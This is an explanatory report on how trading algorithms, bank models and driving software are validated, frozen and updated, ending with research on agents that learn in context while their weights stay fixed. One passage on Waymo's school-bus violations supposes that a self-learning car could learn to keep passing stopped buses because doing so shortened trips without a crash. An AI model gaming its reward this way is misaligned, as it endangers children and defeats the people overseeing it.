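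Most of the firms that the FCA examined had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. But some had no clearly documented definition, or had outdated testing and deployment procedures. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used formal attestations to make sure that two of the firms improved.

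A firm that buys an algorithm from a vendor stays responsible for it under RTS 6. But firms in the FCA review that used such algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the product. Such a firm may find it hard to judge whether a retrained version is a material change.

Every year the firm also reviews all its trading algorithms and the controls around them. Its risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has that function, and senior management approves it. The review includes a stress test in which the systems must handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This tests the systems' capacity, not how accurately a model forecasts in an unfamiliar market. If the broker retrains its model monthly, there is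 only one annual review for every twelve versions, so the review can't replace a test at each update.

Finally, the broker may replace the algorithm with a better one. RTS 6 requires the broker to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, but has no separate procedure for removing the old code. In at least one case, code that a firm had stopped using years earlier caused enormous losses.

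### Knight Capital's faulty update

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened. Knight was updating its order router, the program that split each order it received into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a trading programme for retail investors. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It also reused the flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg.

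A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old Power Peg function. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. However, Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares in 2005 and hadn't retested Power Peg afterwards, so the function kept sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

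The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of individual orders would have done almost nothing. A check on the total shares bought or sold for each parent order would have caught the fault at once, as would a firm-wide position limit that could block orders. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but had not connected the limit to a control that could stop the router.

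Knight's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but flagged orders kept arriving and activated Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an old version usually limits the harm from a bad update, but this old code was safe only as long as no order carried the flag, so the staff would also have had to undo the change to the orders.

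Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $850,000 in the five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert, before staff could start to react. Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails mentioning an error with Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. The loss came from a change in the scaffold (s in the earlier notation) that differed from one server to the next, not from learning. Knight could have prevented it by checking that all eight servers ran the same approved code, but not by freezing its models.

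### What bank guidance adds

Banks also use models to price loans, estimate losses and calculate how much capital they need. The guidance for these models is separate from the trading rules, though a bank that trades by algorithm may have to consider both. The main US guidance for fifteen years was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator, issued in 2011. It called for a review of each model at least once a year and validation of material changes.

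SR 26-2, the source of this report's definition of validation, replaced the previous guidance on 17 April 2026. Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as more closely tailored to each bank's risks. It should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. There is no fixed annual review, and the timing and frequency of validation now depend on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes.

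Validation still generally comes before a model's first use, but in urgent cases a bank may use the model before validation is complete. It should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. If markets changed suddenly and an old model stopped working, a bank might reasonably prefer a partly tested replacement with a low limit on its use. But the exception could become routine, since a trading desk can describe almost any missed opportunity as urgent.

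After a model enters use, the bank compares its outputs with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and 3% do. The bank might recalibrate or redevelop the model, or it might apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output, such as adding one percentage point to each prediction. An overlay changes the bank's decisions without changing the model.

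The guidance is unenforceable, but the Federal Reserve notes that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. RTS 6 is binding law, so treating the two as a single "financial regulation" model for AI would overstate how strictly the US controls changes to bank models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in its third footnote. It still covers other AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that a bank uses to forecast trading volumes, but not to an agent based on a large language model that does the same task. The footnote leaves banks to determine suitable controls for such agents through their own risk management. In the bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

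The Bank of England's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and deals more directly with models that recalibrate themselves. It expects banks to monitor these models and recognise when accumulated changes call for fresh validation, a problem ESMA later raised for trading algorithms. Under either approach, a bank can let a model recalibrate automatically if the bank knows how far the current version has moved from the validated one.

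### How often trading models change

The claim that trading firms freeze their models is partly right at best. The rules require a check before substantial changes to an algorithm, and the FCA's review shows that most of the ten firms had one. But ESMA's warning about accumulated recalibrations would make little sense if firms retested everything whenever they changed a parameter. Many trading algorithms probably combine decision rules that rarely change with parameters that the firm updates much more often.

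There is very little public evidence on how often firms recalibrate or retrain their models. Neither ESMA's briefing nor the FCA's review gives figures, and the FCA's review doesn't discuss machine learning at all. Trading firms have good reason to keep this information secret, because a retraining schedule could help a competitor work out how quickly a signal loses its value, and perhaps when the firm's behaviour is about to change.

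Surveys don't supply the missing information. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) covers 728 firms that ESMA and national regulators surveyed in 2025. Of the 836 uses of AI they reported, only 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Nearly half of the 836 were still in development or experimentation.

The survey may understate how much trading firms use machine learning. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* points out that it asked each firm for no more than three main uses, so a firm with fifty trading models could report at most three of them. The sample is also unusual, with 319 of the 728 responses coming from Portugal and Malta and only 8 from the Netherlands, where several large algorithmic trading firms are based. ESMA's own briefing, published six days before the survey results, states that AI has transformed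 algorithmic trading.

There is more evidence on where firms use AI than on how often they update it. FMSB consulted its members, who include practitioners from trading firms, and reports that they do not give AI full autonomy in trading. It also understands that firms don't currently use generative AI directly in trading. These practitioners know the systems well, but they have an interest in persuading regulators that existing controls are adequate. FMSB's review is not an independent audit.

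A trading model trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep learning once it is in use. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, for example for selling shares at a better price. A firm can train such a model in a simulator, freeze it, and then put it through the usual release checks. Researchers at JPMorgan reported in 2018 that the bank was running its second reinforcement-learning system for placing orders, but this does not mean that the system learned from each live trade. Firms rarely disclose whether they use online learning in live trading.

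Firms probably update their models at different intervals, and the earlier calculation of the best interval suggests why. If a volume forecast becomes less accurate within days and a test takes minutes, a firm might retrain every night and run an automatic release gate each morning. A model for a slow investment strategy may have too little new data to justify this, because a few more weeks of returns are weak evidence of whether it has improved. A "frozen" model could therefore be fixed for a day at one firm and for a year at another.

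FMSB and ESMA also differ on how much a firm must understand about a model that keeps changing. FMSB argues that as models become more complex, there will be practical limits to explaining their internal decisions, so firms should concentrate on monitoring outputs and on independent controls. ESMA expects trading algorithms to be explainable and firms to be able to describe how AI affects their decisions. FMSB's approach works well for harms that can be measured against a limit, such as an excessive position, but less well for market manipulation, where a series of individually normal orders may be illegal because of their pattern or purpose. RTS 6 requires separate surveillance for manipulation, and a firm that can't explain a pattern may find it hard to decide whether an alert is justified.

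Regulators are aware of the issue but have not made special rules for it. ESMA notes that RTS 6 doesn't specifically address AI, and advises national regulators to check how firms account for AI in their annual reviews. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. In the UK, the law firm CMS reports in *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* that the FCA has said it will keep monitoring the use of algorithms as firms rely more on automated trading and investment decisions.

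### When unchanged strategies failed together

A fixed model may pass every test and still lose money because other firms change their behavior. In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by statistical methods lost heavily, although the overall stock market moved comparatively little. The funds did not publish their trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Khandani and Lo studied the losses by simulating a simple strategy that such funds might have used.

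Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. A short sale is the sale of borrowed shares, which profits if the price falls. With N shares in the portfolio, the position in share i on day t is

wᵢ,ₜ = −(Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Rₘ,ₜ₋₁) / N

Here Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the share's return on the previous day and Rₘ,ₜ₋₁ is the average return of all the shares. If a share fell by 3% while the average rose by 1%, the strategy buys it in proportion to the 4-percentage-point gap. The positions change every day with the prices, but the rule has no parameters to retrain.

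In the simulation, the average daily return before trading costs had already fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund could partly make up for this by borrowing more, but that also multiplied its losses. Khandani and Lo calculated the returns for a fund that held $8 of positions for every $1 of its own capital, with $4 in shares it had bought and $4 in shares it had sold short.

| Day in August 2007 | Return without added borrowing | Return with $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
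|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

By Thursday evening, the fund with added borrowing would have lost about 25% of its capital. If it had kept its positions through Friday, it would have ended the week's last four days down about 7%.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to repay lenders. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had sold short. As their losses grew, these funds reduced their positions too, which moved prices further in the same directions. When the selling stopped, prices recovered. They present this as a hypothesis because they inferred it from a simulation and reported hedge-fund returns, without records of who traded what.

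The same fixed rule lost heavily for three days and then recovered most of the loss, so a change in the model isn't needed to explain either result. Even careful validation on past prices could hardly have shown a fund this danger, which depended on how many other funds held similar positions and how much they had borrowed.

Faster learning might not have helped. A model retrained on the losses from Tuesday to Thursday could have learned that the previous week's pattern had reversed, and bet the wrong way on Friday. A limit that made a fund cut its positions after a set loss protected it from bankruptcy, but the fund's sales added to other funds' losses, and it missed much of Friday's recovery.

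## How driving systems are approved, fixed and updated

Trading rules limit what an algorithm can do but leave firms free to retrain it. From 2021, a UN working party on vehicle regulation discussed whether cars should learn on the road at all, and one participant suggested considering a general ban. The official summaries of the rules that followed do not list a ban. The rules cover how a manufacturer changes approved software, how it argues that a vehicle is safe, and what it monitors afterwards.

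### The UN debate on freezing

The working party, GRVA, prepares rules for the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29. Governments vote on the rules, but industry bodies join the discussions, including OICA, which represents carmakers worldwide, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers.

Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) led to an early dispute. Russia's expert argued that AI was just software, so regulators should write no design requirements for it, and that nobody could verify how well AI systems performed. CLEPA's expert replied that there were ways to do so, including statistical tests and black-box tests, which check a system's outputs without examining its internal workings. CLEPA also raised the unresolved issue of continuous learning in individual vehicles, which would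 weaken those tests.

In September 2022 the working party discussed *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. OICA's expert agreed with the FIA on online learning. He also supported the working party's view that a new version of AI-based software needs approval before deployment if it is relevant to the vehicle's type approval. In type approval, an authority assesses one type of vehicle and issues a certificate that covers every vehicle of that type. At the same meeting, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, called for makers to freeze and test AI software before deploying it. The US expert questioned whether AI needed regulation.

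In the May 2023 discussion of CLEPA and OICA's *Initial points and terms to support discussions around the use of AI* (2023), France's expert welcomed the idea that software should be "validated and then frozen". The ITU's expert advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning features in vehicles, and warned that new map data could make driver assistance and automated driving perform worse. Freezing a network's weights would not prevent this, because the car can still receive a new map.

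The principle then moved into a document with little legal force. The carmakers had drafted a resolution, and Germany's expert asked whether its recommendations would be too weak. By January 2024 the working party had replaced the word "resolution" in the title with "guidance document". According to the session records that accompany the final text, Canada and the European Commission saw no need for WP.29 to endorse it, while OICA wanted an endorsement. WP.29 adopted the text in June 2024 as "considerations". UNECE's summary includes the advice to validate AI before deployment, but no ban on online learning.

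The recorded arguments were about what an authority can test and approve, not about accidents caused by cars that had learned on the road. The debate is therefore good evidence that governments and industry found it workable to test a system, freeze it and then deploy it, but weak evidence about how dangerous it would be to let cars keep learning on the road.

### How an update passes under Regulation 156

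UN Regulation 156, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, is the main way the principle is put into practice. It binds vehicle makers in the countries that apply it, including the EU's member states and Japan. A maker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing software updates, and an approval for each vehicle type.

Suppose a maker retrains the network that detects lane markings for an approved lane-keeping system. The update passes through these steps:

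1. The maker records the new version together with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that reveals any later alteration.

2. It identifies the vehicles that should receive the update and confirms that their hardware and other software are compatible with it.

3. It assesses whether the update affects an approved system, or any other system that the vehicle needs for safe driving, and whether it adds or changes functions.

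4. If the update affects characteristics covered by the approval, the maker notifies the approval authority. The authority may accept that the existing approval still holds, extend it, or ask for more tests. An extension or a new approval also requires a new software identification number.

5. The maker protects the file against tampering, and informs the vehicle's user before installing it. If an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

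6. The maker keeps records of all this for the authority to inspect.

The identification number lets an inspector read from the car which approved software it should contain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a similar number for driverless vehicles, which identifies the software that contributes to the approved characteristics of the automated driving system. Knight Capital had no equivalent check in 2012, when one of its eight servers was still running old code.

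Regulation 156 makes online learning impractical without mentioning learning. If each of 1,000 cars changed its own weights once a day, the fleet would produce 365,000 versions a year, and step 4 could apply to any of them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a paper on AI in automotive safety systems, regulated safety systems do not train incrementally in the field, and retraining creates a new version, which the maker must validate, verify and assess again before a controlled update. The summary describes this as how such systems work, not as a prohibition.

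Step 3 is the weak point for neural networks. The maker is the first to judge whether a change matters, much as a trading firm decides what counts as a material change. Retraining can alter behaviours it was not meant to touch, so the maker has to rely on tests that may miss the altered behaviour. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK proposed in April 2026 that poor change management and a lack of independence between developers and testers be added to a UN catalogue of AI risks.

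### What the 2026 rules add

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two regulations with matching technical requirements for vehicles that perform the whole driving task. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. The other, a global technical regulation, is also open to countries such as the US, where makers certify their own vehicles. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, a country that supports a global regulation is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, but can decide that it cannot do so and explain why.

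The rules depend less on fixed tests than earlier vehicle rules did. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, as recorded with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The safety management system is the maker's procedures for developing, checking and maintaining the driving system throughout its life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Once vehicles are on the road, in-service monitoring collects evidence on how they perform.

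A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the car yields to pedestrians at night. The maker would support that claim with results from simulation, a test track and public roads, the three kinds of validation named in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). It would also have to show that the simulator was realistic enough for its results to count. If the maker later retrains the perception network, the argument may keep its structure, but most of the evidence for the claim will have come from the old network.

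The required level of safety is hard to measure. Automated driving must be free from unreasonable risk and at least match a "competent and careful human driver". The EU's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that the draft global regulation sets no baseline for the human driver and no threshold for sufficient validation. It also says the draft is unclear about how a maker may change a vehicle's operating domain after certification. The alliance has an interest in light regulation, but without a threshold an authority would struggle to decide whether a retrained version had passed.

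How the rules treat AI remains unsettled. The draft global regulation included a statement on the use of AI, which CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025) sought to clarify six months before adoption. The draft text also described the regulation as technology-neutral, which makes a specific ban on one way of learning less likely. None of the official summaries of the adopted rules mentions learning in service. In practice, the approval of software versions restricts such learning far more than any statement about AI does.

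Regulators have yet to settle many questions about AI in driving systems. UK and Germany's *AI* (2025) led WP.29 to set up a separate group on AI, on the grounds that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI. The group's April draft, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that existing rules may need to be evaluated to address how AI is tested and updated. Japan has since proposed examining "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on automated driving systems plans at least two rounds of amendments to the June 2026 rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

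In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate how a maker manages its data, models, testing and changes, without having to re-approve each model update, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A maker could then correct a dangerous fault without waiting for an authority. But the authority would be trusting the maker's procedures where the UK had identified weaknesses, and it would need auditing skills that the UK and Germany said authorities lacked. Updates would still have to pass a check before release, but the maker would have more control over that check.

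Monitoring vehicles in service can partly make up for weak evidence at release. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the 2013 US death rate. Near misses are more frequent than deaths, so they can reveal a bad update sooner. The European Commission tested such warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time. However, the records come from human driving, and an automated vehicle may fail without first following another vehicle too closely.

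### How Waymo retrains and releases its driving model

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, learns a lot from its cars' experience on the road without letting each car learn individually. US makers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo mostly decides for itself whether to release a new version. This account comes from Waymo's publications, and no outside body has confirmed all of it.

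Waymo describes two learning loops. One runs in simulation, where a driving model tries manoeuvres and a second model, the critic, scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the driving model's weights to raise its scores. The model can fail thousands of times without endangering anyone, but the realism of the simulated road users and the accuracy of the critic's scores limit what it learns.

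The other loop starts with logs from the fleet. Suppose a car waits too long at a junction and blocks a cyclist. The critic flags the episode, and Waymo generates better alternatives, such as pulling back earlier, to use as training data. Waymo then trains a new version, tests it in simulation, and releases it to the fleet only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. A car may therefore behave differently next month because of what another car encountered today.

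Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the critic on one large "foundation" model, which may be a weakness. If that model represents a rare object badly, the driver may mishandle the object and the critic may not flag the mistake. Human review and evidence that doesn't depend on that model are therefore important.

Other developers also use "continuous learning" for retraining away from the road. Motional's *Technically Speaking* describes a framework that searches fleet data for rare cases, such as pedestrians in feather costumes, then labels them, retrains the models and evaluates the result. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems* argues that AI's ability to learn makes traditional, static approval inadequate. In systems like Motional's and Waymo's, the weights do not change between updates, so the difficulty for approval is mainly the number and size of the updates.

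In 2025 Waymo published twelve criteria for deciding whether a release candidate is ready, including cybersecurity, collision-avoidance tests and the predicted rate of collisions. In an earlier collision-avoidance study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the driver who had to respond to another driver's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for a model of a human driver who never looked away.

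Those figures date from 2022, and Waymo has replaced the software many times since. By September 2025 the company had reported 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. That record also spans many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one.

Waymo also has a separate layer on board that checks the trajectories, or planned paths, that the driving model proposes. The company hasn't published the full rules, but basic physics shows how such a check can work. A car travelling at speed v, which reacts after time r and brakes at rate b, needs a stopping distance of

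d = v·r + v²/(2b)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 3 + 18.75, or about 22 metres. If a stationary car is 20 metres ahead, the check can reject a plan to continue at that speed and trigger harder braking or a different path. Retraining the driving model doesn't change this calculation, because it doesn't use the model's weights, but the check still requires the perception system to detect the stationary car.

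### What still changes on the road

A car with frozen weights still has to respond to a world that changes every second. Suppose the driving software estimates a cyclist's speed with the rule

v̂ₜ = v̂ₜ₋₁ + K·(zₜ − v̂ₜ₋₁)

where v̂ₜ is the new estimate, v̂ₜ₋₁ the previous one, zₜ the latest measurement and K a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the previous estimate was 5 metres per second, the latest measurement is 6, and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 5.3. The estimate adapts many times a second, while the rule and K stay as they were during validation.

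The driving system can adapt in several such ways, which differ in how long the changes last and how far they spread:

| What changes | Example | How long it lasts | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking of road users | A cyclist's estimated speed rises to 5.3 metres per second | Until the cyclist is out of range | One car |
| Sensor calibration | Software corrects a camera that has shifted by a fraction of a degree | Until the next correction | One car |
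| Map | A car reports a closed lane | Until the road reopens | Potentially the whole fleet |

Testers can examine tracking and calibration in advance because both have a narrow purpose and a known range. For example, a maker can reject a calibration that moves a camera by more than one degree and send the car for service.

Maps are closer to a shared memory. Waymo has described how its cars detect changes to a road and share them with the rest of the fleet. This is useful when roadworks begin overnight, but a mistaken report could make many cars avoid an open street or, worse, rely on a lane that no longer exists. The ITU's expert warned about this kind of change in 2023. A maker can reduce the risk by requiring several cars to confirm a change and by letting sensor readings override the map.

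### Tesla's frequent releases and China's limits

Tesla also trains its driving networks centrally and sends them to its cars over the air. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began releasing version 14.1 to selected owners in October 2025 and version 14.2 in November, with several smaller releases in between. It usually sends a new version to a small group first, then to more owners if no serious problem appears.

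These staged releases resemble the pilot trades that precede a trading algorithm's full launch. The supervising driver is an additional control that a driverless taxi lacks. But drivers can become inattentive when a system works well most of the time, and other road users never agreed to take part in the test.

A Tesla update in October 2021 shows the risk of updating driving software and the value of being able to restore an old version. Tesla sent version 10.3 of its test software to a limited group of owners. A communication fault between two onboard chips caused false collision warnings and, in some cars, unexpected braking. Tesla received reports within a day and returned cars to the previous version while it prepared a fix. The later recall covered about 11,700 vehicles. Releasing the update to a small group limited the harm, but customers still found the fault on public roads.

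In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice tightening supervision of over-the-air updates. At a meeting in April, the ministry told carmakers not to use customers to test driver-assistance software through remote updates, and to test updates sufficiently and get approval before releasing them. The ministry also wanted carmakers to update less often.

The April meeting followed a fatal crash in March of a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance. The ministry's concern seems reasonable, but releasing fewer updates doesn't necessarily make cars safer. Cars keep a known fault for longer if the fix has to wait, and a maker that releases less often may put more changes into each release, which makes it harder to find the cause of a new failure.

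According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory standard for more highly automated vehicles on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. The standard includes rules on how a vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue.

### When the fixed version was wrong

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix struck the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and the software misjudged how the pickup would move. The second crash happened too soon for Waymo to have corrected the software after the first. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and finished in January 2024. It then recalled the old software on 444 vehicles. In the US, a software correction for a safety defect counts as a recall even if no car returns to a workshop.

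The December 2025 recall involved a far more familiar situation, a stopped school bus. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year in August and 20 November.

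Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. It had already updated their software by 17 November, a month after NHTSA opened its inquiry. The Austin district continued to report violations after the update, which had passed Waymo's release gate even though the correction was incomplete. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

After two school weeks without a violation, the district would have had reasonable evidence that the correction had helped, provided that buses and Waymo cars met as often as before. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. If violations occurred independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in two weeks would be exp(−1.5 × 2), or just under 5%. Two clean weeks would not have shown that the problem was gone, because even at a rate of one violation every two weeks, the chance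 of seeing none in that time would be about 37%.

Drift doesn't explain the failure well, since school buses had not changed how they stop. The software version handled a known part of its operating domain badly. An onboard check for collisions might not have caught the problem, because a car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nothing. A car learning from its own experience could have learned to keep passing stopped buses, because it finished the trip slightly sooner and without a crash. People outside the car had to recognise the behaviour as a violation.

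A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness. A substation fire contributed to the cut, which affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets and at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo reported that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

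A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to answer. A test of one car at one dark junction would have found only a short delay, because the failure appears only when the test includes the whole fleet and the people who support it.

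The power cut also made many cars need help for the same reason at the same time. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a small fleet, but the same precaution became a bottleneck as the fleet grew.

Three days after the power cut, Waymo said it was updating the fleet to give the cars specific information about power failures, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also planned to revise its confirmation procedure and emergency plans. The update, as Waymo described it, appears to change the cars' inputs and rules rather than involve a full retraining, which may explain why the company could act so quickly. Such a change still needs testing, because a car that asks for help less often will sometimes proceed when a person would have told it to wait. But stopping was not harmless either, since a stationary car at a junction can block other traffic, including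 emergency vehicles.

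## How agents learn while their weights stay fixed

Waymo had to update its software before its cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. An AI agent can often change its behaviour without an update, because training can give a network both skills and a procedure for learning from new information without changing its weights. Researchers demonstrated this in 2016 with networks far smaller than today's language models.

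### Learning in the hidden state

In a game with two slot machines, each machine pays out with its own unknown probability, and the player has 100 pulls. A good player tries both, then mostly pulls the one that seems better. The next game uses new machines, so the player has to learn again.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 games of this kind. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step and carries forward a set of numbers, its hidden state. With h for the hidden state, a for the network's choice, r for the reward and θ for the weights,

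hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ), aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ; θ )

The researchers reset h before each game, and training adjusted θ to raise the total reward. This favoured weights that made the network use early rewards to choose later pulls.

They then froze the weights and tested the network on new games. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the Gittins index, which has stronger guarantees. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance, because its hidden state held no information about which machine paid more. The published scores average the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical network may have done worse.

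Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) published the same idea in the same month, in *RL²*. A slow learning algorithm sets the network's weights, and the trained network then runs a fast learning algorithm in its hidden state. With ten slot machines and 100 pulls, their network collected an average reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it collected less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance, which suggests that the training algorithm caused the gap. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces this line of work from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

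A learning procedure acquired this way fits the games used in training. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of machines whose payout probabilities always added up to one, so a loss on one machine was evidence for the other. A network that had learned this rule would make errors if the machines were unrelated, even though the same weights had worked well before.

These experiments also show how to validate a model that learns while its weights are frozen. Each test game ran from the reset of the hidden state to the last pull, so the score included the network's behaviour both before and after learning. An agent that keeps notes for months has no comparable point at which a test could end.

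### Learning from examples in the context

Language models use a different type of network, the transformer. For each position in a text, the transformer's attention layers compute a weighted sum of information from other positions. Researchers first noticed in GPT-3, a 2020 language model, that such a network could learn a new task from examples in its input.

A small regression problem shows how this can work. Suppose the context contains two examples of a rule, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, followed by the query x = 3. Ordinary training would fit a line y = wx by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from w = 0, with N examples, half the mean squared error as the loss and step size η, the first step gives

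w = (η/N) · Σ xᵢyᵢ

With η = 0.4, this is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The same prediction can take another form:

ŷ = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query) = 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6

This is a sum of the examples' y-values, each weighted by how well its x matches the query. A simple attention layer computes this kind of sum. The slope of 2 is not in the layer's own weights. If the examples were (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same layer would predict −3.

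von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, proved that an attention layer can carry out such a step, provided that it omits softmax, the usual normalisation of the attention weights. They then trained a layer of this kind on random regression problems, with ten examples in each. Its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) contains a related proof for transformers with several layers.

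The step size in the example suits its inputs. With x = 1 and x = 3 instead, the layer would estimate a slope of 4 from examples with a slope of 2. Training finds a step size that works well on average across the training problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, states more generally that the training distribution shapes the algorithm a model uses in context.

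Researchers disagree about whether large language models learn this way. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 can do regression from examples, but that doesn't show how they do it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method than gradient descent, one that accounts for the curvature of the error.

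Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raise broader objections in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. The earlier experiments trained networks on the same kind of problem that they later tested, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text. The proofs also require some weight matrices to consist almost entirely of zeros, but those of LLaMA-7B, a real language model, do not. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's output changed when the researchers reordered eight examples. They call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis. Von Oswald and colleagues had themselves expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

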